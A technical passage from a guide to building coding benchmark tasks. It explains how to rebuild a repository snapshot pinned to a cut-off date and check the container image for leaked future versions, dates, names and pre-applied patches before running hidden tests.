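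The worst of the three tabread snapshots came from an edited 2.4.0 archive, in an image that also contained tabread 2.6.0. The repository still exists, so the task maker can rebuild both the snapshot and the image. The main steps, starting from a base image older than the cut-off, are:

```bash
git clone "$REPOSITORY" tabread
cd tabread
git checkout "$BASE_COMMIT"
CUTOFF=$(TZ=UTC git show -s --format=%cd \
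  --date=format-local:'%Y-%m-%dT%H:%M:%SZ' HEAD)
uv pip install -e . -r test-requirements.txt --exclude-newer "$CUTOFF"
```

The fourth command prints the commit's date in UTC, which avoids the time zone error. The last command installs tabread in development mode, along with test tools released before the cut-off. The tablecheck version that caused the problem was released after the cut-off, so uv now installs an older one that accepts the snapshot.

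If tablecheck had no release that old, the task maker could tell uv to ignore tablecheck's dependency on tabread. This would work only if tablecheck can run with the snapshot, and its code might still mention `keep_empty`, so replacing the tool would be safer.

The task maker then replaces the git history with a single commit. In this example, the version number is stored in a file, so it stays at 2.4.0.dev0.

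The next step is to run the tests. The row `a,,c` should still produce two fields, and an empty patch should fail the hidden tests. With the gold patch, both the hidden tests and the older ones should pass. Intermittent bugs need more than one run. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* runs each crashing input ten times, and the six-container check in *CodeMidas* serves a similar purpose. The gold patch should be tested in a temporary container so that no repaired files end up in the task image.

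Finally, the task maker repeats the file checks on the finished image:

| Check | Edited archive | Rebuilt snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Reading `a,,c` | Two fields | Two fields |
| Original gold patch | Doesn't apply cleanly, because some of its text is already there | Applies, and the tests pass |
| File comparison | Changelog, documentation, code comment, metadata file | Nothing unexpected |
| Dates | 2 April 2025 | Nothing |
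| Versions above 2.4.0 | "Will be removed in 3.0" | "Will be removed in 3.0" |
| Issue numbers | #418 | Nothing |
| Names | `keep_empty` | Nothing |
| Installed copies | tabread 2.6.0 | None besides the snapshot |

The remaining version warning is the same false alarm as before. Development mode may add a metadata folder to the project. The task maker can add this folder to the list of permitted extra files after checking its contents. If the agent's own software is added to the container later, the search for installed copies has to run again afterward.
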